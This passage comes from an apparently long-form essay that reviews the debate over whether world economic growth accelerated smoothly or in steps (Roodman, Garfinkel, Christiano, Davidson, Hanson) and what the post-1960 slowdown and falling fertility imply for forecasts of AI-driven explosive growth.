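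Roodman's re-examination left him doubting steady growth as much as infinite output. The best explanation he knew for steady growth, from Charles Jones, attributes it to population growth. But US population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s, while income per person has kept growing at about the same rate. Without a better theory, Roodman could not rule out that the last two centuries were a pause in the acceleration or the start of a slowdown. He took the model's infinities as a sign that the human system is unstable and might surge or collapse. He considered AI the most plausible cause of a surge and also a possible cause of a collapse.

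Dylan Matthews of Vox came away from Roodman's work thinking that the gap between humanity's best and worst futures might be literally infinite. A commenter on the same discussion thread thought Roodman had fixed a small inconsistency in how to estimate a naive model, but had learned nothing new about whether an explosion was coming. That criticism is fair about the forecast, but the fix also let Roodman measure where the naive model fails, which people using simpler curve-fitting had judged by eye.

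Roodman has since made a bolder argument for taking the projection seriously, in his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He points out that the model's expected future output is infinite, so giving it even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the combined expectation infinite too. He treats this as a practical reason to assign higher odds to extreme outcomes. But the same reasoning applies whether the weight is one in two or one in a trillion, so it doesn't help decide how much weight the model deserves. It also relies on infinite output, the one part of the model that everyone agrees is false.

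*How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post about transformative AI (TAI), advises against using the model to predict when TAI will arrive, but finds it useful as evidence against the claim that a transformation on that scale would be out of line with history. The evidence supports this more modest use, since growth has sped up enormously before and a simple equation with roots in ordinary economics reproduces the broad pattern. But the equation cannot predict when AI might restart the feedback from output to growth on which Kremer's loop depended.

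## Smooth acceleration or a few steps

Roodman's model assumes that one process of acceleration runs through all of history. In September 2020, three months after Roodman published it, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether growth had sped up at all between the spread of farming and the centuries around the industrial revolution. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* came out of a hobby project he had mostly finished before Roodman's work appeared. Garfinkel disputed the claim that, until the 20th century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model. He found "very little empirical support" for it and thought a single change from farming to industrial economies fit the evidence at least as well.

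Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few steps affects what we can infer from history about AI. If growth accelerated for ten thousand years because output fed back into growth, then AI that restores the feedback should restart the acceleration. The past is a much poorer guide if growth jumped once, for reasons peculiar to early modern Europe.

### Guesses about ancient populations

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in McEvedy and Jones's atlas, published decades earlier. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane soon made a broader case against the atlas in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He went through its figures country by country and found suspiciously regular growth. England gains 750,000 people in each half of the 17th century, and Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from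 1650 to 1800. For 35 percent of countries, growth between the years 1 and 1000 is identical. The atlas gives a population for Burma in 400 BCE, but the only counts it cites are a survey of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

Maddison revised only 23 percent of these country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent for 1500, so the output series contain many of the same guesses.

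Guinnane also thinks McEvedy and Jones wanted their figures to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If he is right, the data are biased towards exponential growth, which is Garfinkel's side of the dispute. The worry about Kremer's regressions had been the opposite, that a low figure for the year 1 made growth look smoothly accelerating. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation that when economists use these populations to study past economies, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" that went into the figures. The same problem affects tests of the shape of growth that use them.

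### A regression that stops before industry

Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to world population from 10,000 BCE but left out the modern period, because any lasting rise in the growth rate produces a positive scale exponent, B. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2 percent a year, a regression on the whole period would find B well above zero, even though growth was never hyperbolic.

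With data up to 1700, Garfinkel got a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data don't rule out constant exponential growth (B = 0). As he added later observations, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above zero for most end dates. But that result came mainly from the observation for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

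Roodman objected that Garfinkel should have tested whether B is above zero rather than whether it equals 1, since Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 also implies acceleration. Garfinkel agreed. He had started out testing B = 1 and had only partly rewritten the document.

The regression's interval for B ends near 0.5, which excludes Kremer's simple model but is only just short of the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population. Garfinkel said he would call accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 consistent with the hyperbolic hypothesis if B were not significantly below 0.5. By that standard, his own result is borderline. The data before 1700 can't really distinguish constant growth from the kind of hyperbola Roodman fitted.

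Roodman also objected, as he had with Hanson, that Garfinkel stated no model of error. In Garfinkel's example of steady 2 percent growth after 1700, a hyperbola would first predict too little growth and then too much, and a check like Kremer's for whether the errors are independent might catch the pattern. Garfinkel accepted the criticism in principle, but with such poor data he gave little weight to any result that depended on the choice of error model. He said the regressions had hardly influenced his own view.

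### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano preferred a cruder comparison between dates as far apart as possible. He calculated that if the world grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth. Ten thousand years contain 5.9 periods of 1,700 years, and 5 to the power 5.9 is about 13,000. The usual figures show only about fiftyfold growth. To grow 13,000-fold and reach 170 million people by the year 1, humanity would have had to start with about 13,000 people instead of 4 million.

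But the calculation is very sensitive to the figure for later growth, because it raises any error in that figure to roughly the sixth power. Fivefold growth is about right for output, but McEvedy and Jones's population figures give 3.6-fold growth by 1700. Christiano himself pointed out that if growth between 0 and 1500 was only twofold, the implied earlier growth falls to about 100-fold, which is much more plausible.

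The table repeats his calculation for population, using 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and McEvedy and Jones's figures of 425 million for 1500 and 610 million for 1700. It compares their estimate of 170 million for the year 1 with the 300 million that earlier authorities favoured.

| Population in year 1 | Later period | Growth in later period | Growth over previous 10,000 years at the same rate | Growth over those years in the estimates |
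|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1–1700 | 3.6-fold | about 1,800-fold | 43-fold |
| 170 million | 1–1500 | 2.5-fold | about 450-fold | 43-fold |
| 300 million | 1–1700 | 2.0-fold | about 65-fold | 75-fold |
| 300 million | 1–1500 | 1.4-fold | about 10-fold | 75-fold |

Whether population growth accelerated between the start of farming and the start of industry depends on a disputed estimate of how many people were alive in the year 1. If there were 170 million, growth clearly sped up afterwards. If there were 300 million, growth was nearly constant from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and it slowed down if the comparison ends in 1500.

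Christiano provisionally conceded this. But he thought that discarding the figures for the years 1 to 1500 also removed one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, since growth then was slower than a hyperbola predicts. His view therefore changed little, and he still saw obvious acceleration over longer periods and again after 1500, where the data are better.

He also weighted history by doublings of output rather than by years. If growth tends to speed up once every few doublings, a thousand years in which output hardly doubles provides little evidence either way. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about 8.1 times from 1500 to 2019. On this view, the last five centuries count for more than the previous 115, and for most of them growth sped up gradually instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied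 that a change from farming to industry could easily take a few centuries and proceed unevenly, so data since 1500 don't help much in choosing between the two accounts. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also gave population a one-time boost early in the period.

### What changed with industry

Garfinkel's alternative is a "phase transition", in which some barrier held growth back until a fairly brief change removed it. He listed features that set farming economies apart. Agriculture made up most of production. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Goods and news travelled no faster than the wind or an animal. Almost everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree, and many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist. Contempt for commerce was common, few people believed in progress, and organised research contributed almost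 nothing to growth.

To illustrate how such changes could be connected, he summarised the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Manufacturing and trade also encouraged literacy and numeracy. Eventually organised research became worthwhile, and growth that had begun with trade could continue through innovation.

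Garfinkel thought Kremer's emphasis on population fit poorly with where the Industrial Revolution happened. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. He also imagined the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE living on a larger Earth with today's population. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than we do, which is hard to believe of people without writing, cities or metal tools.

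Roodman replied that "technology" in growth theory covers everything that affects how much a society gets from its inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population may also improve institutions and culture faster, because more societies try different arrangements and copy the ones that work. This broad definition makes Kremer's theory less naive but harder to test, since almost any historical change can count as technology.

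Christiano argued that if the seven drivers of growth on Garfinkel's list each change in their own time, their combined effect should be smooth. A jump requires all seven to change together, and Garfinkel had no simple explanation for why they would. Garfinkel answered that historians can observe that they did change together without knowing why. That is a fair answer, but it makes the case for a jump depend on the historical record rather than on the list. Christiano found the shift from foraging to farming easier to accept as a step. If total food is what people forage plus what they farm, and only the farmed amount rises steadily, growth speeds up when farmed food overtakes foraged food.

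China was the hardest case to agree on. Its population more than doubled in the 18th century, and Christiano thought it would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, a gap he attributed to noise. Garfinkel said that almost all historians disagree. The new American crops could grow on marginal land, which explains much of the population growth, and one set of estimates shows Chinese industry shrinking by half between 1600 and 1840 while income per person fell by a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge looked like a blip, but would still have bet on another burst of innovation within 500 or 1,000 years. A model with that much noise is consistent with almost any single country's history, so it is little use for predicting whether something will happen this century or in one of the next few.

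### Charcoal, bones and English wages

Some of Garfinkel's evidence came from archaeology rather than from McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists can radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and other remains and use the number from each period as a rough measure of population, after correcting for the greater loss of older material. The studies Garfinkel reviewed mostly show short, huge surges, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, followed in many regions by flat or falling population. Over the millennia that contain these surges, growth was comparable to the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If that is right, farming brought a burst of growth rather than the start of a steady climb. This was Roodman's favourite part of the document, and it made him more open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

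Christiano was less impressed, because the surges come at different times in different places, and random histories generated by a smoothly accelerating model also look like two curves joined together. He asked whether "intensive agriculture" was a definite event or a label researchers attached to whatever date output began to rise. Garfinkel wasn't sure, and put the chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three.

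Later work has not settled whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few steps. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) note that researchers have inferred population booms and busts after farming arrived in several parts of the world, but don't yet know whether early farming caused them. When the Santa Fe Institute described a new statistical method in 2021, it warned that analyses go wrong when the available dates are skewed towards a particular period.

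The genetic evidence held up less well. A commenter pointed out that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which measures genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe with better technology wipes out another. Garfinkel agreed that these estimates are probably poor evidence of total population. The objection may also apply to the genetic estimates Hanson based his hunting mode on.

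The best new evidence on premodern growth comes from English wages. When land is fixed, as in Kremer's model, more workers mean lower wages. After the Black Death of 1348 and later plagues, England's population fell by half and real wages rose. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If productivity had risen, the same number of people would have earned more. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) turns this reasoning into a statistical model covering 1250 to 1870. It estimates productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

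England shows no growth for 350 years and then a clear break, but this supports Garfinkel less strongly than it first seems to. The estimate for the years before 1600 has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point a decade either way, and Kremer's theory requires very little growth at that stage. His world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of only about 0.3 percent a decade, if land matters as much as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate. They note that Kremer's "glacially slow" growth lies within their margin. One country is also a poor test of a theory about the whole world, since England could copy inventions from elsewhere.

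Productivity began to rise well before steam engines, so coal can't have started the rise, as Garfinkel had already granted. But production came to depend much less on land after 1760. Before then, 1 percent more land raised output by about 0.54 percent, and by 1860 it raised output by only 0.29 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the industrial revolution to this change, because steam power freed energy production from the land. That fits Garfinkel's view that reliance on plants for energy had put a soft ceiling on growth.

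### The parameter that decides Kremer's model

Garfinkel also reported that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if newer data supply one of its key parameters. Kremer's general formula shows how this can happen:

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

If research output is proportional to population (ψ = 1) and land's share, 1−α, is a third, B falls to zero when φ is −2. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage progress made by a given number of people by a factor of eight. Roodman took the same factor from a pessimistic reading of recent American data. With the higher land share of 0.54 for preindustrial England, a factor of about 3.6 is enough to bring B to zero.

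A model that predicts hyperbolic growth under Kremer's original assumptions predicts constant or slowing growth with modern estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find. (Growth in Roodman's illustrative economy can stay hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find much faster than that model allows, because capital and skills also grow with output.) But those estimates come from American research laboratories and may not apply to ancient farmers, who improved their methods mostly by working the land. Judging from histories of agriculture, Garfinkel thought Kremer gave innovation too much credit for premodern growth. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets rather than better techniques.

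### If history moved in steps

Garfinkel still thought that anyone who accepted that the growth rate had jumped twice, with farming and with industry, should consider at least one more jump more likely than not. Roodman was less sure that past jumps implied future ones, and gave significant weight to the possibility that there would be no more.

Christiano argued that the dispute hardly affected his forecast. He treated acceleration as random, with a significant chance of occurring during each doubling of output, and concluded only "maybe, maybe not" about the near future. His odds were much the same if he called past accelerations revolutions but couldn't predict the next one. He still considered this an important correction to the common assumption that the future will resemble recent decades.

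Claiming that another jump will probably happen at some point is much weaker than claiming that one will happen this century. By Hanson's figures, output doubled about nine times in the hunting mode, eight in the farming mode and ten so far in the industrial mode, with two jumps along the way, or one per 13 or 14 doublings. If output keeps doubling at its 1973 to 2019 pace, it will double about three and a half times by 2100, which gives a crude estimate of roughly a one-in-four chance of a jump by then. With only two jumps to count, the true rate of jumps could easily be half or double this estimate.

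Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, had cited accelerating growth in a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he considered how his argument would change if past growth had instead come in a few distinct modes. His best guess was that the data fit acceleration, though ambiguously. If they didn't, he would have to give up Roodman's projection, but he expected one based on Hanson's modes to show a good chance of explosive growth this century too. That expectation depends on Hanson's assumption that the next transition will resemble earlier ones, and the crude count gives it less support than Karnofsky suggests.

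His main argument did not depend on history, because most growth models imply that output would accelerate explosively if machines took over both research and production. Karnofsky had cited the long record as a sign that the feedback in those models operates in the real world, so the case would be somewhat weaker without it. He had also used the record to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence for any forecast that breaks with steady growth. Two past jumps are enough to show that steady growth has not been the rule, but he thought a long acceleration would show it better.

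## The end of hyperbolic growth around 1960 and what it implies

Even if growth accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, it no longer does. World output grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than in any earlier period, and it has grown more slowly since. Davidson lists this among the objections to his own report. As an argument, it runs:

- Forecasts that growth will speed up again rest on the hyperbolic trend in the historical record.
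- That trend ended around 1960.
- So the forecasts have lost their support.

The conclusion follows only for forecasts based on the trend alone. A trend can end because its cause disappeared, and anyone who expects the cause to return can still expect faster growth.

The best-known account of the break is a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He called it very speculative and credited Christiano with most of the good ideas. Alexander plotted the world economy's doubling time at each date against the number of years before 2020, using logarithmic scales for both. The points fall near a straight line until about 1960, when the doubling time stops shrinking. He wrote that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England who extended the line would have expected infinite output in the early 21st century, give or take a century or two.

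The record is much less regular than that. On a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, when output grows by some factor, the time left until output becomes infinite is divided by that factor raised to the power 0.55. Output tripled between 1950 and 1973, so 1.83 times as many years were left in 1950 as in 1973. The curve would therefore reach infinity 28 years after 1973, in 2001. The table repeats the calculation for other periods in Roodman's data.

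| Growth during | Points to infinite output in |
|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | about 700 CE |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | about 1000 |
| 1–1000 | about 4800 |
| 1400–1500 | about 1950 |
| 1500–1820 | about 2260 |
| 1820–1870 | 2062 |
| 1870–1913 | 1980 |
| 1913–1950 | 2036 |
| 1950–1973 | 2001 |
| 1973–2019 | 2054 |

The dates have stayed within a century of one another only since 1820. A reader of the essay noticed that Alexander's plot left out several estimates, including those around the year 1, and that counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead of 2020 brings the latest points close to the line. But the slowdown is real, since Christiano's version, which like AI Impacts' puts the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, shows the same break without any reference year. Output more than quadrupled between 1973 and 2019. On a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55, that should have more than doubled the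 growth rate, but the rate stayed below its level in the 1950s and 1960s.

### What ended, and when

"Around 1960" is shorthand for several changes spread over about ninety years. Fertility in the developed countries has fallen since about 1880, even as incomes rose. Income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Davidson saw clear acceleration in data for the United States, England and France that began in 1700 or 1800, but very little in data that began around 1900.

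The world followed decades later, because poorer countries were still catching up and their populations were growing faster. World population growth peaked in 1968. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024), which plots United Nations figures, shows the rate dropping from 1.8 percent around 1988 to 1.25 percent by 2005, pausing for a decade and then falling again. It uses a 2022 UN projection in which population peaks at 10.4 billion in 2086.

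For world output, the change since the 1960s is less clear. Jabberwocking's blog post *Raw data* describes sixty years of slowing growth, while a commenter saw one unusually good decade followed by flat average growth. The objection is therefore stronger when it is based on frontier economies, where acceleration ended earlier and catch-up growth does not obscure the trend.

Growth has stopped accelerating before. Roodman pointed out in his essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Davidson compared the earlier pauses with the current one by how much output rose during each. Output rose 1.7-fold in the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE and not at all in the one from 1200 to 1400. Since 1970 it has risen 5.4-fold without growth accelerating. In frontier economies, the pause has lasted about 120 years, during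 which output has risen ten- to fifteenfold.

The current pause is short in years, but world output has doubled about two and a half times during it, and frontier output more than three times. Output less than doubled during each earlier pause. If growth depends on the size of the economy, as the hyperbolic model assumes, doublings are a better measure of a pause's length than years, and by that measure this pause has no precedent. Roodman's model, fitted to French income per person, also put every observation after 1870 below its median forecast.

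Underlying growth at the frontier may even have been weaker than the steady measured rate. Davidson cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues that 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US output per person over about sixty years came from better use of talent, as professions opened to women and people of colour. A country can make that gain only once. Frontier countries were also devoting a growing share of their resources to research, which should have sped growth up. The objection's second premise therefore holds, with an earlier date for the rich countries.

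### Why growth turns steady when births stop following output

The usual explanation for steady growth is a semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find and continued growth requires ever more researchers. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, writes the growth rate of technology, g, as

g = c·N^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, N is the number of people who come up with ideas, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional people contribute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is Kremer's equation in different notation, with β equal to 1 − φ.

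If N grows at a rate n, then g itself changes at the proportional rate

λn − βg

Technology growth speeds up as researchers are added and slows as discoveries accumulate. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology, g, moves towards λn/β and stays there. For example, if λ is 1, β is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology settles at 1 percent growth a year, whether it started out faster or slower.

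Before the demographic transition, n was not constant, because better technology fed more people. Under Kremer's Malthusian assumptions, population grows 1/ℓ times as fast as technology, where ℓ is land's share of output. Putting n = g/ℓ into the expression above gives

(λ/ℓ − β)·g

If λ/ℓ is greater than β, growth feeds back on itself and accelerates. So if population growth stops depending on output, that change alone is enough to turn acceleration into steady growth.

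Davidson attributes the end of acceleration to the demographic transition. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if population had continued to respond to output, even with returns to research diminishing as steeply as recent American estimates suggest. Without that response, acceleration would have ended even if returns had diminished much more slowly. He concludes that the slowdown is not evidence against the older models, and even confirms that they work only while population responds to output.

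The slowdown in growth around 1960 is consistent with Kremer's fuller model and its successors, but does not confirm them. In these models, fertility falls when people become rich enough or when technology advances fast enough. Economists built them decades after fertility had fallen, so the models had to fit a slowdown that was already known.

Davidson's counterfactual also assumes that people can multiply as fast as the economy allows. If land's share were 10 percent, technology growth of 1 percent a year would require the population to grow by 10 percent a year, which is biologically impossible. If families had stayed large and population had grown at a ceiling of 3 percent, n would have been constant and, with the same λ and β as before, technology growth would again have settled at 1 percent. Acceleration would therefore have ended even without smaller families, though later. According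 to Alexander, Christiano suggested that England reached such a point around 1650, when technology began to improve faster than people could multiply and incomes started to rise. Factories can produce machines much faster than parents can raise children, so machine researchers could restore the link from output to ideas without being limited by human population growth.

The semi-endogenous account also has a weakness, which troubled Roodman. It does not easily explain why American income growth held steady while population growth fell fourfold. The share of people doing research rose, and countries such as Japan joined the frontier and added their researchers. The model can explain the steady growth if these changes were large enough to make up the difference. But it does not explain why they should have offset slower population growth so closely, and neither change can continue forever.

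Davidson still gives the model about a 75 percent chance of explaining recent growth, mainly because the alternatives are worse. Most of them produce steady growth only if some parameter takes exactly the right value. He found one exception, a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms keep forming and spread research spending more thinly. Peretto's model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

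### Ideas that are harder to find

The rival explanation is that discovery became harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared research effort with progress in several fields and in the American economy as a whole. Charles Jones derives a β of about 3 from their results when λ is 1. This is equivalent to the factor of eight per doubling of technology that Roodman took from American data.

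If β was much lower in the past, acceleration could have ended even while population still responded to output. Nobody measured research effort in earlier centuries, but β can be roughly inferred from the growth record. Roodman estimated the scale exponent for population, which is λ − ℓβ in this notation, at 0.56. If λ is 1 and land's share, ℓ, is a third, β is 1.3. With the higher land share of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues found for preindustrial England, β is 0.8. Over the long run, then, ideas seem to have become harder to find less than half as quickly as in modern America.

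This evidence slightly favours the rival explanation. The population figures behind the 0.56 are poor, and research laboratories may not be comparable to farmers trying out seeds. The evidence also doesn't show that ideas became harder to find around 1900, whereas fertility in the rich countries did change at about the right time.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. If the demographic transition ended the acceleration, machines that do the work of researchers would make up for the slower population growth. If more steeply diminishing returns to research ended it, the machines would face those returns too, and their numbers would have to grow fast enough to overcome them. Davidson accepts that this second explanation could be right, but replies that returns might diminish less steeply again, since discoveries may come more easily in some periods than in others. That possibility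 gives no reason to expect an easier period this century.

Both causes could have operated together. In the expression λn − βg, a lower n and a higher β each reduce growth. A century of steady income growth is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### What happens when the number of researchers stops growing

Steady growth in this model lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. The table starts with technology improving by 1 percent a year and sets λ at 1 and β at 3.

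| Yearly growth in researchers | Technology growth after 50 years | After 100 years | Level of technology after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.56% | 0.44% | 1.8 |
| 0% | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.6 |
| −1% | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.4 |

Technology keeps improving, though ever more slowly, if the number of researchers stays constant, but it approaches a ceiling if that number shrinks. Charles Jones calls the latter case the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. He calculates that if population falls by 1 percent a year, income per person ends up only 60 to 90 percent higher than today. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income per person would level off at 2.7 times today's level.

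A falling world population is no longer a remote prospect. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), though the UN's figure of 2.25 births per woman is still slightly above it. They examined 236 countries since 1950 and found fertility trending downward in 219, with none levelling off. They write that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1, and they expect slow economic growth as a result. Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement.

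IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) lists a shortage of inventors and scientists among the main economic worries. It also projects that the share of people over 65 in countries with shrinking populations will rise from 17 percent in 2025 to 31 percent by 2050.

Hanson now takes this possibility more seriously than his own earlier forecasts. His Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* assumes that innovation depends on economic activity, so an economy that shrinks to half its peak produces at most half as many innovations a year. A commenter objected that innovation would then slow rather than "grind to a halt", as Hanson had put it. Hanson replied that if the economy keeps shrinking exponentially, each new period adds a smaller fraction to the total of past activity, and that fraction tends to zero. This matches Charles Jones's ceiling, but it describes the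 distant end of a long decline. In the last row of the table, technology is still improving after a century.

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he used to expect a rapidly growing world economy by default. He now expects economic decline and a pause in innovation to begin in about 40 years and last several centuries, until groups with large families, such as the Amish, have repopulated the world. Human-level AI before then is among the "off chances" that could prevent this. He didn't withdraw his growth modes, but he no longer mainly expects a new mode within a century, for reasons unrelated to the historical fit. His formulas for past modes contain only output and time, so a falling population doesn't affect them.

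However, some recent evidence suggests that lower birth rates need not reduce economic output. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues compared countries over seventy years. According to a summary from MIT, one fewer birth per hundred people was associated with about 22 percent higher output per working-age adult forty years later, and total output was no lower. The main reason seems to be that firms short of young workers adopted labour-saving technology.

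This is good evidence that ageing countries can stay productive, but it hardly tests the semi-endogenous model. A country with few births can use ideas from everywhere else, so comparing countries cannot show what happens when the whole world has fewer inventors. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that countries that lost more soldiers in the Second World War, mostly young men, later had higher income per person. Countries that lost more civilians, which reduced population without changing its age structure much, had lower income. The second result is consistent with a smaller population being a disadvantage in itself, although civilian deaths also went along with other wartime destruction.

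*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gives a less pessimistic account of population decline than Charles Jones does. In its model, output can still outpace a shrinking population if the research channel is strong enough. That depends on the same disputed quantities: how much additional research adds and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Productivity that rises by a constant amount

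*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) disputes the assumption, common to all these accounts, that productivity at the frontier has grown exponentially. (The first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) The paper studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If American productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year. That increment was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent forty years later, when productivity had doubled.

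An additive model fitted to productivity from 1947 to 1983 closely predicted actual productivity from 1984 to 2019, while an exponential model fitted to the same years predicted far too much. Over the longer series from 1890, the additive model's squared errors in ten-year forecasts were less than half as large as the exponential model's. In a test that began with a 90 percent prior probability on the exponential model, nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model by the end of the sample. The additive model had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries.

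Jones and colleagues say the data reject a path for productivity that curves strongly upward but could not rule out one that curves slightly upward, and they don't claim that productivity follows an exact straight line. Their data could not distinguish the two models until the late 1960s, partly because of a break in the 1930s, when the yearly increment more than tripled. They cite earlier work in which frontier productivity rises in roughly straight lines from 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930, and 1930 on, with a larger increment in each period.

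The break also helps explain why American income growth looks so steady over 150 years. A jump in percentage growth in the 1930s followed by a gradual decline can average out to something close to a constant rate. Investment also helps explain the steadiness. If capital keeps pace with output and earns a third of income, output per hour rises as productivity to the power 1.5, so its yearly increments grow even though productivity's do not. Its percentage growth still declines, however. If productivity keeps adding 0.025 a year, American output per hour will about double between 2026 and 2100, whereas growth of 2 percent a year would more than quadruple it.

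Additive growth is therefore as much a problem for people who extrapolate 2 percent growth as for people who extrapolate a hyperbola. Its implications for AI depend on how research effort changed. Jones and colleagues infer that φ is close to zero, meaning that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. That follows if research effort was constant. If research effort was growing, productivity can rise by constant increments only if φ equals minus the growth rate of research effort divided by that of productivity. With research effort growing by 3 percent and productivity by 1.5 percent, φ is −2, close to the steep estimate from Bloom and colleagues. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain why research productivity has fallen.

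Additive growth is compatible with either main explanation of the slowdown. It describes an economy in which existing knowledge does not speed up its own growth, but it does not cover an economy that could use its output to build more researchers. The breaks in 1830 and 1930 show that the increment can change for reasons outside the model.

### If there was no hyperbola to end

Garfinkel's reading of history challenges the objection's first premise rather than the second. If industrialization was a one-time change, growth rose from one level to another between roughly 1500 and 1900 and then levelled off, so nothing special needed to happen in 1960. Davidson notes that most papers on very long-run growth emphasise such a structural change. In one he cites, by Hansen and Prescott, scarce land holds the economy back until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that use little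 land.

On this reading, there is no historical evidence that feedback from output to ideas ever accelerated growth, so restoring that feedback with machines has no precedent. Garfinkel concluded in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that there is less reason to expect a future explosion than others had supposed. Davidson replies that anyone who cites past steps in growth to rule out explosive growth (above 30 percent a year) must explain why steps happened before but will not happen again. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that explosive growth remains possible.

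Under Hanson's growth modes, by contrast, the levelling off is no sign that another jump won't come, even though growth hasn't accelerated since 1900. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he explains that two forces roughly cancel within a mode. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer and more knowledgeable world can pursue more innovations, which speeds it up. An industrial economy therefore normally grows steadily until the next mode begins.

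In the semi-endogenous equation, the same two forces balance because growth adjusts until they do. Hanson observes this balance but doesn't explain it. His view also has trouble with the slowdown, since a mode should not slow after it has taken over. Both his 1998–2000 models implied an industrial doubling time of 15 years or less, but output has taken about 21 years to double since 1973. The average since 1950 is 18 years, so the discrepancy is smaller if the postwar boom was a temporary burst of rebuilding and catch-up.

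### Forecasts that survive

The objection defeats forecasts that simply extend the curve. Roodman's median date of 2047 is the clearest example, although he never took it literally. Such forecasts depend heavily on data from centuries when more output still meant more people. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter records, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not if they began in 1600. Anyone who thinks the demographic transition changed how growth works has little reason to base a forecast date on medieval data.

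Someone with no view about the causes of growth should also give the objection some weight. Davidson thinks that 120 years of steady growth, after centuries of acceleration, are reason to be agnostic about the next 80 years. The long pause makes a spontaneous return to the old trend less likely, but not absurd.

Forecasts that name a mechanism are consistent with the end of hyperbolic growth. Hanson's 1998 model of machine intelligence never used the historical curve, and Christiano's argument for continuous takeoff depends mainly on how technologies improve. Davidson's case uses history, but it predicts the pause as well as the acceleration and makes any new acceleration conditional on AI that can replace human workers. The end of hyperbolic growth still leaves these forecasts without recent evidence, because for more than a century the frontier has not had the feedback they rely on. Davidson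 concedes that the semi-endogenous models' success in explaining this period is a reason for caution about using them where labour can multiply again.

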